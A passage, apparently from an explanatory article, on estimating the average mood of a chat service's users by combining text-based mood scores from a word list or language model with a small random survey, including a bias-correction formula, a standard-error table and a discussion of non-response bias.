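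A word score can fail even if W is significantly above zero. Suppose the score falls by 0.02 points when a person's mood falls by a full point. The 0.2-point drop in mood that the operator cares about would lower the average score by only 0.004 points. In the earlier example, an increase in personal chats from 5% to 10% moved the average by 0.015 points, as much as a 0.75-point drop in mood would. Unless the operator can remove such shifts, the score fails at the chosen threshold.

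### Using a small survey to correct a large set of scores

Once a survey is running, the operator can combine it with the scores. A model first turns each user's score into a predicted mood. The survey then shows how far the predictions are off, and the operator applies the correction to everyone:

corrected average = f̄(all) + [ȳ(surveyed) − f̄(surveyed)]

Here f̄ is the average predicted mood and ȳ is the average answer. Suppose the predictions for a million users average 6.80. In a random sample of 2,000 users, the predictions average 6.77 but the answers average 6.30. The predictions are therefore 0.47 too high on average, and the corrected average is 6.80 − 0.47 = 6.33. The survey alone would have given 6.30. The corrected average is slightly higher because the sampled users happened to have lower predicted moods, on average, than the whole population.

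This removes any error that affects the sample and the population equally, including the positivity of a word list and a shift in topics. How much precision the scores add depends on r, the correlation between predicted and reported mood. If σ is the standard deviation of the answers and n the number of people surveyed, the standard error is about

σ√((1 − r²)/n)

With σ = 2 and n = 2,000, the scores of a million users are worth this much:

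| Scores added to the survey | r | Standard error | Survey answers needed for the same precision without scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.045 | 2,000 |
| Nearly uninformative | 0.05 | 0.045 | 2,005 |
| Lexicon, at its level in Quan and colleagues' study | 0.318 | 0.042 | 2,225 |
| Language model, at its level in the same study | 0.640 | 0.034 | 3,388 |

If the correlation in ordinary chats is 0.05, scoring a million people gives the operator about as much information as surveying five more. Even the lexicon's best correlation would reduce the number of survey answers needed by only 225. A good language model could be worth using, especially for small groups or for days between surveys, but a survey of 2,000 people is hard to beat for a weekly average. If 10% of people respond, that takes 20,000 invitations a week, so a service with a million users would invite each of them about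 once a year.

The corrected average can still be biased because 90% of the people invited don't answer. Suppose people who answer are 0.2 points happier than people with the same scores who ignore the invitation. The corrected average is then 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 points too high, about five times the standard error with the language model. The operator has scores for both groups and can weight the answers to match, which helps a little but can't correct for a difference in mood that doesn't appear in the text. To estimate that difference, the operator could pick a few hundred non-responders at random, offer them a reward for answering, and compare their answers with those of the people who answered without one.
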